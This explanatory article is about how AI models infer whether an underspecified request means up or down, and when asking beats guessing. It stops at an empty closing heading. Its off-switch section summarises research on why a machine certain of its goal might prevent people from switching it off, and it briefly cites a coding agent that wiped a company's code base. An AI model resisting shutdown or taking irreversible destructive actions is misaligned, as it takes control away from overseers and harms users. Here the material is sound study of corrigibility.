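# Requests That Do Not Say Which Way: How AI Models Infer the Intended Direction of Change

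## Requests that leave out the direction of change

When people ask for a number to be changed, they often don't say whether it should go up or down. They know which way they mean, and a colleague at the next desk would usually know too. A language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has to infer the direction from the other information it has, or ask.

How hard it is to infer the intended direction of change depends on the request. "Reduce the error rate" states the direction. "Optimise the error rate" doesn't, but hardly anyone wants more errors, so a listener who knows what an error rate is can infer that it should go down. "Change the temperature by two degrees" is harder because people want a room warmer on some days and cooler on others, so general knowledge about temperature doesn't help. The listener needs a fact about the particular room or person, such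 as that the person has just put on a jumper. Without one, the listener can only find out by asking.

A model that gets the first request wrong has failed to follow an instruction. If it gets the second wrong, it has missed something about the world that most adults know. If it gets the third wrong, it may not be missing that kind of knowledge. Nobody supplied the information it needed, and its mistake was acting without it.

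Context can also override convention. An engineer stress-testing a speech recogniser might ask for the noise setting that "optimises" the error rate and mean the one that produces the most errors.

### A quantity and a sign

The *target quantity* is what the speaker wants changed, such as temperature, length or error rate. The *direction*, or *sign*, is whether it should go up or down. We write a request as a pair (q, s), where q is the target quantity and s is + or −, with a question mark in place of anything the speaker left out.

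| Request | Pair | What the listener must supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Lower the rent" | (rent, −) | nothing |
| "Adjust the thermostat" | (temperature, ?) | the direction |
| "Turn it up", in a room with a radio and a heater | (?, +) | the quantity |
| "Make this better" | (?, ?) | both |

*Directional underspecification* covers the last three rows. The pattern in the third row also occurs in single verbs. The linguists Naumann, Petersen and Gamerschlag describe "rise" as underspecified for its attribute, because the verb specifies the direction but not what is rising.

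Two more terms are easy to run together. The *conventional direction* is the way people normally want a quantity to move, down for error and up for accuracy. The *default direction* is the one a model chooses when neither the request nor its context settles the matter. Convention is a fact about people and a default is a fact about a model, and they can come apart. A model that raised every number when in doubt would match convention on accuracy and clash with it on error. (One suspected source of such a habit is addition bias, the tendency to change things by adding or increasing when removing or reducing would do as well or better.)

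Some English verbs, such as "climb", have a default direction. The linguist Beth Levin (2009) writes in *Lexical Semantics of Verbs V* that the verb's basic meaning describes a manner of moving, and that its direction comes from a default or from context. "Kelly climbed the tree" means that Kelly went up, but the word "down" in "Kelly climbed down from the roof" overrides that default. A sensible default should yield in this way as soon as someone supplies a reason.

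Suppose the user meant (temperature, +) when she said "adjust the thermostat". A model that lowers the temperature commits a *wrong-direction error*, because it changes the right quantity in the opposite direction. A model that speeds up the fan commits a *wrong-quantity error*. In *ColorRef*, Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues (2026) measure the two errors separately. They had language models revise a colour after corrections such as "a little darker", then scored movement along the requested axis and movement along unmentioned axes. Without separate scores, making the colour lighter and making it greener would both count simply as errors.

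### Missing, ambiguous or vague

Most people would call all of these requests ambiguous, but philosophers of language use the word more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves it for expressions with more than one meaning, such as "bat". If a man with three sisters says he will visit "one of my sisters", his statement is underspecified rather than ambiguous, because its meaning is clear but it leaves out which sister. Vagueness is different from both. The same encyclopedia's *Vagueness* defines a term as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, as "bald" does.

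"Change the temperature by two degrees" is like the example of the sisters because it leaves out a part, the direction of the change. The meaning of "change" is clear, and two degrees is an exact amount. In the scheme for classifying questions in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), the closest fit is probably the first category, which covers expressions that lack a component a listener would normally expect.

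Direction words can be ambiguous, so a speaker can state a direction and still not convey it. "Turn the air con up" may call for more cold air or for a higher number on the display, as a writer in the South China Morning Post complains. When YouGov (2022) asked 2,357 British adults which way "up" and "down" move the temperature of an air-conditioned room, the most popular answer drew only 64%. In *The Effects of Day of the Week on Temporal Ambiguity Resolution*, 208 people read that next Wednesday's meeting had "moved forward two days". Of these, 61% thought it was now on Friday and 39% on Monday. *Moving Forward in Space and Time* sets out one explanation, which is that some people picture themselves travelling towards future events, so that forward means later, while others picture the events coming towards them, so that forward means earlier. The day on which people are asked also seems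 to matter. Of those who answered on a Friday, 71% said Friday, compared with 53% of those who answered on a Monday.

AI researchers define ambiguity and underspecification differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, because something outside the sentence has to settle its meaning. *LHAW* (2026), which studies long agent tasks, calls a request underspecified only if it can't be carried out without the missing information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous when it is unclear what the user wants, and underspecified when that is clear but facts about the case are missing.

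A missing direction does not fit neatly into any of these. The gap is in the wording, as with the sisters, but filling it requires knowing what the user intended. A model can always carry out the request, in one of exactly two ways. Random guessing would be right half the time, far more often than for a missing address or file name, so people can take a long time to notice that a model cannot tell which direction is meant.

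### Direction and amount

A speaker can also leave out the size of the change, which dictionaries of verb meaning treat separately from its direction. FrameNet, a database that groups English words by the situations they describe, has an entry for verbs like "increase", republished in PreMOn as *Cause_change_of_position_on_a_scale*. The entry has separate slots for the attribute that changes, the direction of the change and its size. "Change the temperature by two degrees" gives the attribute and the size but not the direction. "Make it a bit warmer" gives all three, though it gives the size only loosely.

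Most experiments on vague instructions concern the size of a change. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to increase the share of time that workers spend on a task, using one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced only five distinct typical answers. When the share started at 75%, the typical answer was 80% for all ten words. The instruction stated the direction in all 6,620 runs.

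Loyola and colleagues similarly found that a model could reliably follow a stated direction but still change a colour by an unsuitable amount. When the instruction included a word for the amount, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, moved the colour in the requested direction about 99% of the time. But "much more red" typically produced a step of about 76 units on the colour scale, compared with about 7 for "somewhat more red", so "much more red" badly overshot when the correction needed was 24 units.

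The 99% figure depends on the model interpreting the scale's direction correctly. In a smaller test on 12 colours, Loyola and colleagues first gave Qwen only each colour's coordinates, and it changed the colour in the right direction in 228 of 288 trials. When they added a legend explaining the axes, it did so in all 288. Even when a request states the direction, the model must convert it into an increase or a decrease on a particular scale, and it can get this wrong, much as people do with an air conditioner's remote.

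As a check, both studies also gave the models requests with exact numbers. This is a strict form of a *fully specified control*, which repeats the same task with the quantity and direction stated. It separates a failure to infer what the user wanted from a failure to do it. Tabach's model reproduced the exact numbers every time.

A mistake about the direction of a change can do more harm than a mistake about the amount. Suppose someone is in a room at 19 degrees and wants it at 21. If the model raises the temperature by only one degree, she is still better off than before. If it lowers the temperature by two degrees, the room is at 17, which is four degrees from what she wants and twice as far as if the model had done nothing.

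### Neutral and evaluative verbs

Requests often leave out the direction because the verb is neutral. "Change", "adjust" and "tune" call for a different value but don't specify whether it should be higher or lower than the current one. FrameNet's entry for "change" and "modify", PreMOn's *Cause_change*, has places for an initial and a final value but none for a direction.

VerbNet, a database of verbs, puts "increase" and "lower" in the same class as "shift" and "vary", which don't specify a direction of change.

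A listener can infer slightly more from "adjust" than from "change". In PreMOn's *Adjusting*, someone alters part of a thing to achieve a purpose, and a listener who knows the purpose can often infer the direction from it. In an example sentence from the University of Colorado's *adjust-v; 3 Senses*, people adjust the dial of an electric blanket down if it is too hot. Without the word "down", a listener could still infer the direction from the heat, but not if the sentence left out the heat as well.

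A speaker who asks someone to "improve", "optimise" or "fix" something wants a better state but leaves the listener to work out which direction of change would produce it. FrameNet's entry for "improve", PreMOn's *Improvement_or_decline*, notes that speakers usually leave both the earlier and the later state implicit, since what matters is that the later one is better. In electrical engineering, Electropedia's *optimize* (2013) defines the term as making a performance criterion either as large or as small as possible. Dictionary.com's *optimize* lists a similar mathematical sense beside the everyday one of making something as effective as possible. "Fix" can also mean to hold something where it is, as in "fix the temperature".

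Convention settles the direction for some of these requests but not others, and a little notation shows why. Let V(x) be how good the user finds a value x of the target quantity. To "improve" the quantity is to raise V, so a small change should move x in the direction given by the sign of the slope V′(x) at the present value. For an error rate, V normally falls as the rate rises, so the answer is "down" whatever the current rate. For room temperature, V has a peak, perhaps at 21 degrees, so the answer is "up" below the peak and "down" above it. A listener needs to know both the present temperature and roughly where this person's peak lies, so "optimise the temperature" is no easier to interpret than "change the temperature".

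### What a language model brings to the gap

A language model is a program that calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It writes whole answers by repeating this step. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction for newcomers, advises readers to remember this when a model's behaviour puzzles them. Developers train the model on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match what people wrote. The model presumably learns conventional directions of change during training, since engineers write about cutting errors far more often than about increasing them.

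Developers then usually train the model further on human preferences. Commonly, people compare pairs of answers and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. This training can also shape defaults. When the instruction didn't mention the current share, Tabach's model gave the same answer, 50%, for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". Tabach suggests preference training as one possible cause, because it may reward moderate responses, but the experiment can't show whether it was.

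An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so it can edit a file, query a database or set a thermostat, then read the result and continue. If a chatbot misreads "adjust the thermostat", it only writes something wrong, but an agent can make the room colder when the user wanted it warmer.

When a request leaves something open, a model will often fill it in without showing doubt. Wildenburg and colleagues tested this on 2,123 pairs of sentences, such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". When prompted to compare the sentences in a pair, the best model identified the less specified one 74% of the time. But the models showed little uncertainty when asked to interpret the underspecified sentences. Those models date from 2023 and earlier, but newer work finds something similar in programming. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had coding models attempt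 incomplete task descriptions ten times each. On one set of basic Python problems, all ten programs behaved alike for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the test. In those cases, comparing the programs would not reveal that the description was incomplete.

The missing direction may still leave a trace inside the model. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) reports that ambiguity and underspecification produce markedly different patterns in a network's internal activity, and that neither generally harms performance. It is a separate question whether a model could use such a trace to decide when to ask the user a clarifying question before acting.

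One informal illustration of the bare temperature request comes from *AI Roundtable Debate*, in which the software company Opper made six models pick a direction and argue about it. Claude Opus 4.6 voted for slightly colder. Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, argued for warmer, assuming it was winter. Another participant objected that the question mentioned no season. The models could read one another's arguments and had to choose, so the vote is weak evidence of how often a model would pick either direction on its own. The debate does show how readily a model finds reasons for a default once it has one.

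### Where the evidence comes from

Hardly any research isolates the effect of leaving out the direction of change, and studies of incomplete requests tend to remove other details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), for example, removed the scope, technical terms or user's preferences from complete questions for research agents, alone and together, then scored the answers against the original question. It never removed a direction such as "up" or "down". In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. Average performance across 15 models fell from 90% to 65%, partly because the models made early assumptions about missing details and kept relying on them. Models could well do the same with a wrongly guessed direction, but none of the six tasks was designed to test this.

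So the evidence has to come from related problems. Research on addition bias tests whether people and models prefer adding to removing when either would work. In optimisation modelling, a model turns a written problem into mathematics and must choose whether to maximise or minimise. Wrong choices are easy to count, but the written problem often states the direction. A database request for the "best" rows requires a similar choice, between ascending and descending order. Smart-home studies come closest to the thermostat example, because users say they are cold without giving a temperature. Studies of underspecified agent tasks measure whether a model notices missing information, but this is usually a file, a date or a constraint rather than a direction.

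## How a direction can be inferred, and when asking is better

Suppose someone in an office tells an AI assistant to "adjust the thermostat". The assistant has some evidence about which way she means, such as her clothes and the thermometer reading. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such evidence, and it is easiest to apply to odds. Odds of 3 for "up" mean that up is three times as likely as down, a probability of 75%.

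The calculation starts from the *prior odds*, which reflect how often people who make this request want the quantity raised. Each cue then has a *likelihood ratio*: the probability of seeing that cue if the user wants "up", divided by the probability of seeing it if she wants "down". A ratio above 1 favours up and a ratio below 1 favours down. If the cues are independent, multiplying the prior odds by all the ratios gives the new odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

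log odds of "up" = log prior odds + log r₁ + log r₂ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the ratios of the separate cues. The verb is one cue. "Raise" has an enormous ratio, while "adjust" has a ratio near 1. The conventional direction is strong evidence about an error rate and almost none about room temperature. The present state of the quantity, the user's remarks and her past requests can all count too. (Convention can go into the prior or among the cues, but putting it in both places would double its weight.)

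With some invented numbers, the thermostat works out like this:

| Evidence | Ratio for "up" | Odds of "up" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 1.5 | 60% |
| The user is wearing a coat indoors | 4 | 6 | 86% |
| The thermometer reads 25 degrees | 1/3 | 2 | 67% |

The assistant has learned two relevant facts and is barely more confident than when it started, because the facts point in opposite directions.

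### When cues overlap

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if the cues are independent, meaning that once the user's wish is fixed, one cue doesn't make another more or less likely. Suppose the user is also wearing a scarf, which on its own would also have a ratio of 4. Before the assistant looks at the thermometer, the coat and scarf together would seem to give odds of 24, or 96%. But people who put on a coat often put on a scarf too, whatever they want from the thermostat. Once the assistant has counted the coat, the scarf might deserve a ratio of only 1.2, which gives odds of 7.2, or 88%. The general remedy is to work out each ratio given the cues already counted.

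Cues can also change each other's meaning. For example, it is odd to wear a coat in a room at 25 degrees. The user may have just come in from outside, which would make the coat poor evidence that she finds the room cold. Or she may have a fever, or the sensor may be in the sun, and either would make the temperature reading poor evidence that she finds the room warm. The 67% in the table does not account for these possibilities.

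*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a system that approximates this kind of updating in words. A language model proposes a handful of things the user might mean and scores how well each one fits the conversation. In the underlying formula, the probability of each new message depends on the conversation so far, which in principle prevents the same evidence from being counted twice. In practice, the scores are a language model's judgements, so their accuracy depends on how well the model understands what people mean.

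### What a wrong guess costs

A step in the wrong direction is worse than doing nothing. If the step is the right size, it leaves the user twice as far from her target as she was before, as with the room that ended up at 17 degrees instead of 21.

Let G be the gain from a right step and L the loss from a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. If discomfort grows in proportion to distance from the target, G and L both equal the starting distance d, and acting beats doing nothing whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. But discomfort probably grows faster than distance, since few people mind being half a degree off but most mind being four degrees off. If it grows with the square of the distance, discomfort is d² after doing nothing and 4d² after a wrong step, so G is d² and L is 3d². Acting then beats doing nothing only when the chance of being right is above 75%, so an assistant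 that is 67% confident and can't ask should leave the thermostat alone.

### The threshold for asking

If the assistant can ask, let p be its confidence in the likelier direction and c the cost of a question to the user, including the interruption and the delay. Compared with doing nothing, the two options are worth, on average:

- acting now: pG − (1 − p)L
- asking, then acting on a correct answer: G − c

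Asking is better when G − c is greater than pG − (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives (1 − p)(G + L) > c, so the assistant should ask when

p < 1 − c/(G + L).

G + L is the difference between getting the direction right and getting it wrong, and 1 − p is the chance of getting it wrong. A question is worth its cost when the product of the two is greater than c. (The question must also cost less than G, or it would be better to do nothing than to ask.)

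For a two-degree change with discomfort proportional to distance, G and L are both 2. If a question is as annoying as one degree of discomfort, the threshold for acting without asking is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The assistant that has seen only the coat is 86% confident that the user wants more heat, so it should raise the temperature. The assistant that has also read the thermometer is only 67% confident, so it should ask.

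Horvitz described such thresholds as early as 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and opened the calendar when it was high. The thresholds could change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher probability before opening one.

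So using one confidence cut-off for every request would be a mistake. If L is 98 instead of 2, with the other thermostat figures unchanged, the threshold rises from 75% to 99%. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a fixed probability threshold isn't guaranteed to be optimal when other features of the action vary.

People seem to follow a similar logic. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 118 people read scenarios such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask which cabinet the friend meant, or to just open one. Across the scenarios, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was a second possibility, but a third made no further difference. This pattern would appear if people asked whenever the chance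 of error reached some threshold, and an even chance was enough to reach it. Ratings for asking also rose, though by less, when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

### Checking the rule on a block-building agent

The rule can be checked against a task with published scoring. *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (Whitten, Chen and Baddam, 2026) describes an agent that places coloured blocks by following written instructions, many of which leave out the colour or number of blocks. The agent earns 10 points for a correct structure, loses 10 for a wrong one and loses 5 for asking a question. A guess with probability p of being right is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, points on average. A question that gets a correct answer leads to 10 − 5 = 5 points. The two are equal when p is 75%, which matches the general formula's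 result of 1 − 5/20.

The agent's rules for guessing a missing number were right about 65% of the time, so a guess was worth 3 points on average. Asking was worth 2 points more, and Whitten and colleagues had the agent ask. When they switched off its questions about missing colours and numbers, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 76.7%. The same calculation applies when the missing detail is a direction, although none of the missing details here were directions.

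*Value of Information* (2026) extends the calculation to any number of possible questions. For each one, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and stops asking when no question has a net benefit. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test on this principle, using an optimisation program to compute how much each missing fact can change the best decision. It includes control cases in which the missing fact changes nothing. A missing direction is usually worth asking about by this measure because the two possible answers call for opposite actions.

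Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' results suggest that the calculation helps in practice. They tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about half, roughly the same as a policy of always asking, with about one-eleventh as many questions.

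### Taking a small step first

The assistant could also raise the temperature by half a degree and see whether the user objects. Horvitz similarly recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user a week of her calendar and let her choose.

A small step can take less effort from the user than a question because she only has to respond if the direction is wrong. Let p be the probability that the direction is right, c the effort of answering a question, and k the effort of making a correction. If we ignore the brief discomfort of a wrong step, a trial step takes (1 − p)k effort on average, while a question takes c every time. At 67% confidence, the trial step takes less effort unless a correction takes more than three times as much as answering a question.

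REVOIR counts what the system would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous factual questions, first with the conversation ending at the system's answer and then with the user free to correct that answer. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose for every other method they compared.

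A trial step fails when nobody can undo it. Deleting even part of a database can do permanent damage, and a sent email can't be reliably recalled. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report of a coding agent that wiped a company's code base. A trial step also fails when the user gives no useful response. A room may take an hour to warm up, half a degree may be too little to notice, and the user may have gone home. If she would have stayed silent whether the direction was right or wrong, her silence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an assistant that treats it as approval will become more confident for no reason. Some changes also make things worse before they make them better, so an early complaint can be misleading.

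If an assistant makes a small trial change and observes only the quantity it is changing, it will learn how the setting works but not which direction the user intended. For example, a thermometer can show that the room got warmer, but not that the user wanted it warmer. To infer the direction, the assistant needs evidence about the user.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers have studied a closely related choice, in which a machine can act immediately or first give a person the chance to stop it. A machine that is certain of its goal often has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would remove that reason.

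In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U, which could be positive or negative. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. A human who knows U and chooses well will allow the action only if U isn't negative. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than the other two options. If the robot assigns some probability to each sign of U, waiting is strictly better on average.

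Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, all equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant proposes the hotel first, Alice accepts with probability 60%, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure she wants the hotel, and booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. Asking is still slightly better, but booking would be better if the question itself reduced the value to Alice by even one unit.

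For the thermostat, U is the value of raising the temperature, which is G if the user wants "up" and −L if she wants "down". In the game, the robot does nothing when the human refuses, so the payoff is 0 and waiting saves only L. A user who refuses a warmer room, however, has also revealed that she wants a cooler one, so the assistant can go on to gain G. That is why the asking rule contains G + L. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a similar fix for games with many rounds. It adds a third human reply, "wait", which rejects one action but leaves the robot free to propose another.

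### Miscalibrated confidence

The rule for asking depends on the assistant's confidence being *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. An assistant that counts the coat and the scarf as separate evidence will be too confident and skip questions it should ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian answer. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that calibrated prior probabilities are key to good decisions by language-model agents that have to weigh tradeoffs.

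Overconfidence does more harm when the stakes are higher, so it is tolerable in a thermostat but serious in an agent that can delete files. In the two-degree thermostat example, an assistant that acts when its true chance of being right is 67% averages 0.67, compared with 1 for asking. If L is 98, acting averages about −31, while asking still gets 1.

The theory may not describe language models at all. Neth notes that nothing in their design obviously corresponds to maximising expected value, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when set to use more reasoning effort. The threshold is therefore better used to judge a model's behaviour than to predict it.

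### Fallible users

The derivation above assumed that the user's answer is correct. If it is wrong with probability e, the threshold falls to 1 − e − c/(G + L). *CAPTURE* (2026) proves an equivalent result for choices between two options, if answers are equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

The block-building agent's questions went to another language model, which had the coordinates of the finished structure but not the original instruction. When a question was generic, such as how many blocks should be in "the stack", the answer was wrong 23% of the time because the question didn't specify which stack. That error rate lowers the threshold from 75% to 52%. The question is then worth only 0.4 points, so the 65% guess, at 3 points, becomes the better choice. Whitten and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by naming the colour of the blocks in the question. Because people disagree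 so much about what "up" means on an air conditioner, "Warmer or cooler?" is a safer thermostat question than "Up or down?"

Users can also be wrong about what would be good for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows their literal orders. But it performs worse if it misjudges what they care about or how often they make mistakes. That is a good reason to be wary of applying this argument to directions, because a model that overrides "colder" after inferring "warmer" may have misjudged the user.

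Even a perfectly rational user may lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old or new version of an operating system, but only the user knows which version she has. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1. Code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. If the assistant always waits for approval, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75.

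The problem goes away if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, because the user can then decide with all the facts. In the thermostat example, the assistant would include the reading in its question: "It's 25 degrees in here. Do you want it warmer or cooler?" If the sensor is faulty, the user may notice.

### The burden of questions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also warns that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so often that it is too inefficient to help anyone.

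Some of this burden comes from treating each request separately. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one step ahead, so it can miss benefits that arrive later. If one answer settles ten similar requests, the burden of asking is spread over ten decisions. In the thermostat example, that would raise the confidence below which the assistant should ask from 75% to 97.5%, so it should ask early and then stop asking.

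For this to work, the assistant has to ask for something that stays true. The answer "warmer" is useful today but may be wrong tomorrow if the room is hotter. If the user says she likes the room at 21 degrees, the assistant can compare that with the current temperature and work out the direction each time, until her preference changes.

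## Why models lean towards adding and increasing

The thermostat example used invented starting odds of 1.5 in favour of "up". Real language models also have starting odds, and several experiments suggest that these favour adding and increasing. People often lean the same way, and so does the English text that models learn from. The human habit may pass into text and from there into models, but this is largely inference, because researchers have mostly studied the people, the text and the models separately.

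### People overlook removal

*People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) describes eight experiments on problems that people could solve by adding or removing something. In one, participants had to stabilize a Lego roof that rested on a single block on top of a wide pillar. They could add supports, or remove the block so that the roof sat directly on the pillar. The researchers told everyone that each added piece would cost ten cents. According to Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, only 40 of 98 people removed the block, compared with 60 of 99 in a second group who were also told that removing pieces was free.

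That reminder gave people no new information. In an interview, the University of Virginia's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving*, Adams says that when the researchers quizzed both groups, they knew removing was free. Many people in the first group therefore probably didn't think of removing the block, rather than considering it and rejecting it. People were also more likely to miss a good removal when they had other things to think about, and less likely when they had several attempts.

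The same lean appears outside the laboratory. Meyvis and Yoon (2021) note in *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* that when a university's new president asked for ideas to improve it, only 11% of the replies involved getting rid of a rule, practice or programme.

### Were the instructions already tilted?

Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, objected that the wording of these experiments already favoured adding. They used a method that scores two words as similar when they appear in similar texts. "Improve", which appeared in the instructions, scored 0.22 with "addition" and 0.03 with "subtraction". "Change" scored 0.22 and 0.16, so it leaned the same way but much less. The instructions also said "add or subtract" and never "subtract or add".

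Fischer and colleagues also criticised the materials. In one task, people made a pattern of green and white squares symmetrical by clicking squares to switch their colour. About 63% of the squares started white, so there was more room to add green than to remove it. Turning a green square white also only counts as removal if you see green as the pattern and white as the background. They predict that people might show the opposite preference on a green page.

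These objections explain why people might add more often in general. They don't explain as well why the two Lego groups differed, since both faced the same structure. Fischer and colleagues reply that ordinary instructions already contain a hint to add, so a reminder about removing supplies the only new hint. That is possible, and hard to rule out because researchers have to use words to tell people what to do.

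The objection matters less for language models. A model usually receives its request in words, so any bias towards adding in the word "improve" is part of the request's effect on the model. If a model responds to "improve this report" by making it longer, the user gets a longer report whether the cause is a general preference for adding or the associations of one verb.

Attempts to repeat the human results have had mixed success. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Fillon and others (2022) collected 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones, a ratio of about four to one.

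*People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) found a much weaker lean towards adding. Whether the Lego instructions mentioned adding or taking away first made no difference. People who only removed Lego pieces were clearly outnumbered only when the researchers combined those who only added with those who did both. On neutral grids, adults added and removed about equally often. Swedish adults tended to remove more than Americans did, though not on every pattern, and with only 25 Swedish and 30 American adults in the Lego and grid tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance. In a computer game, people who had just learned to open doors by removing blocks mostly went on removing them. The results suggest that the lean depends heavily on the task and on recent experience.

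### "More" and "less" in English

Fischer and colleagues had looked at only a few words. Winter, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better*, followed up with a much larger study of English. They first counted seven pairs of words in a collection of American speech and writing from 1990 to 2012. The word for the larger quantity was more common in every pair:

| Pair | Count of the first | Count of the second | Ratio |
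|---|---|---|---|
| add / subtract | 361,246 | 1,802 | 200 |
| increase / decrease | 35,247 | 4,791 | 7.4 |
| more / less | 1,051,783 | 435,504 | 2.4 |
| many / few | 388,983 | 230,946 | 1.7 |

The first ratio probably overstates the lean towards adding, because "subtract" is mostly used in arithmetic, while people also "add" salt, friends and comments. The everyday opposite of "add" is usually "remove" or "take away", which are not in the table. "Increase" and "decrease" make a fairer comparison.

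Winter and colleagues also tested whether words for "more" appear in more positive surroundings than words for "less". Finding positive words around "more" would mean little without that comparison, because positive words are common in English. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012), in *Positivity of the English Language*, found that they made up between 64% and 79% of the most frequent words in song lyrics, tweets, books and newspaper articles. The word for "more" had the more positive surroundings in all four pairs that Winter and colleagues could check, but with so few pairs, their analysis left about a 19% chance that the true difference runs the other way. Across 8,813 verbs, they also found a reliable but weak link, with verbs used more like "add" than "subtract" tending to have slightly more positive ratings.

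The most relevant result for vague requests comes from Winter and colleagues, who measured whether verbs of change are closer to "add" and "increase" or to "subtract" and "decrease". They represented each verb as a list of numbers summarising the contexts it appears in. Every synonym of "change" they tried was closer to "add" and "increase", including "adjust" and even "moderate". Synonyms of "improve" leaned further that way, with an average gap of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for synonyms of "change". Most English verbs lean this way to some extent, but these two groups were well above average, at the 81st and 86th percentiles.

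They then gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, phrases such as "I suggest we change this by" and compared the probabilities of "adding" and "removing" as the next word. After synonyms of "change", "adding" was typically almost three times as likely as "removing". After synonyms of "improve", it was about fourteen times as likely. The difference matters because "improve" usually doesn't specify a direction.

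Some of the findings may not carry over to other languages. FORRT's *More is Better* lists a German study by Wolfer (2023), which confirmed the results on word frequency and word order but found inconsistent results when comparing verb contexts.

### Why scales take the name of their upper end

Many names for quantities come from the word for the high end of the scale. "Length" comes from "long", "height" from "high" and "strength" from "strong". We can ask "How old is the baby?" without implying that she is old, but "How young is she?" suggests that she is young. Linguists call "old" the *unmarked* word because it can stand for the whole scale from young to old. Unmarked words are also often more common, and Winter and colleagues suggest that adding is the unmarked case in English.

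One plausible reason is that we measure these quantities upwards from zero. A plank can be two metres long, but there is no natural point from which to measure its shortness.

The naming habit could faintly suggest an increase even when the speaker wants a decrease. "Adjust the length" contains a relative of "long" and nothing related to "short", even if the speaker wants the text cut. "Temperature" and "price" give no such hint. An easy test would be to compare "adjust the brightness" with "adjust the darkness" and see whether the answers move in opposite directions. The experiments on models described below didn't include this comparison, so any effect of the names on a model's choices is a guess.

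### GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same tasks as people

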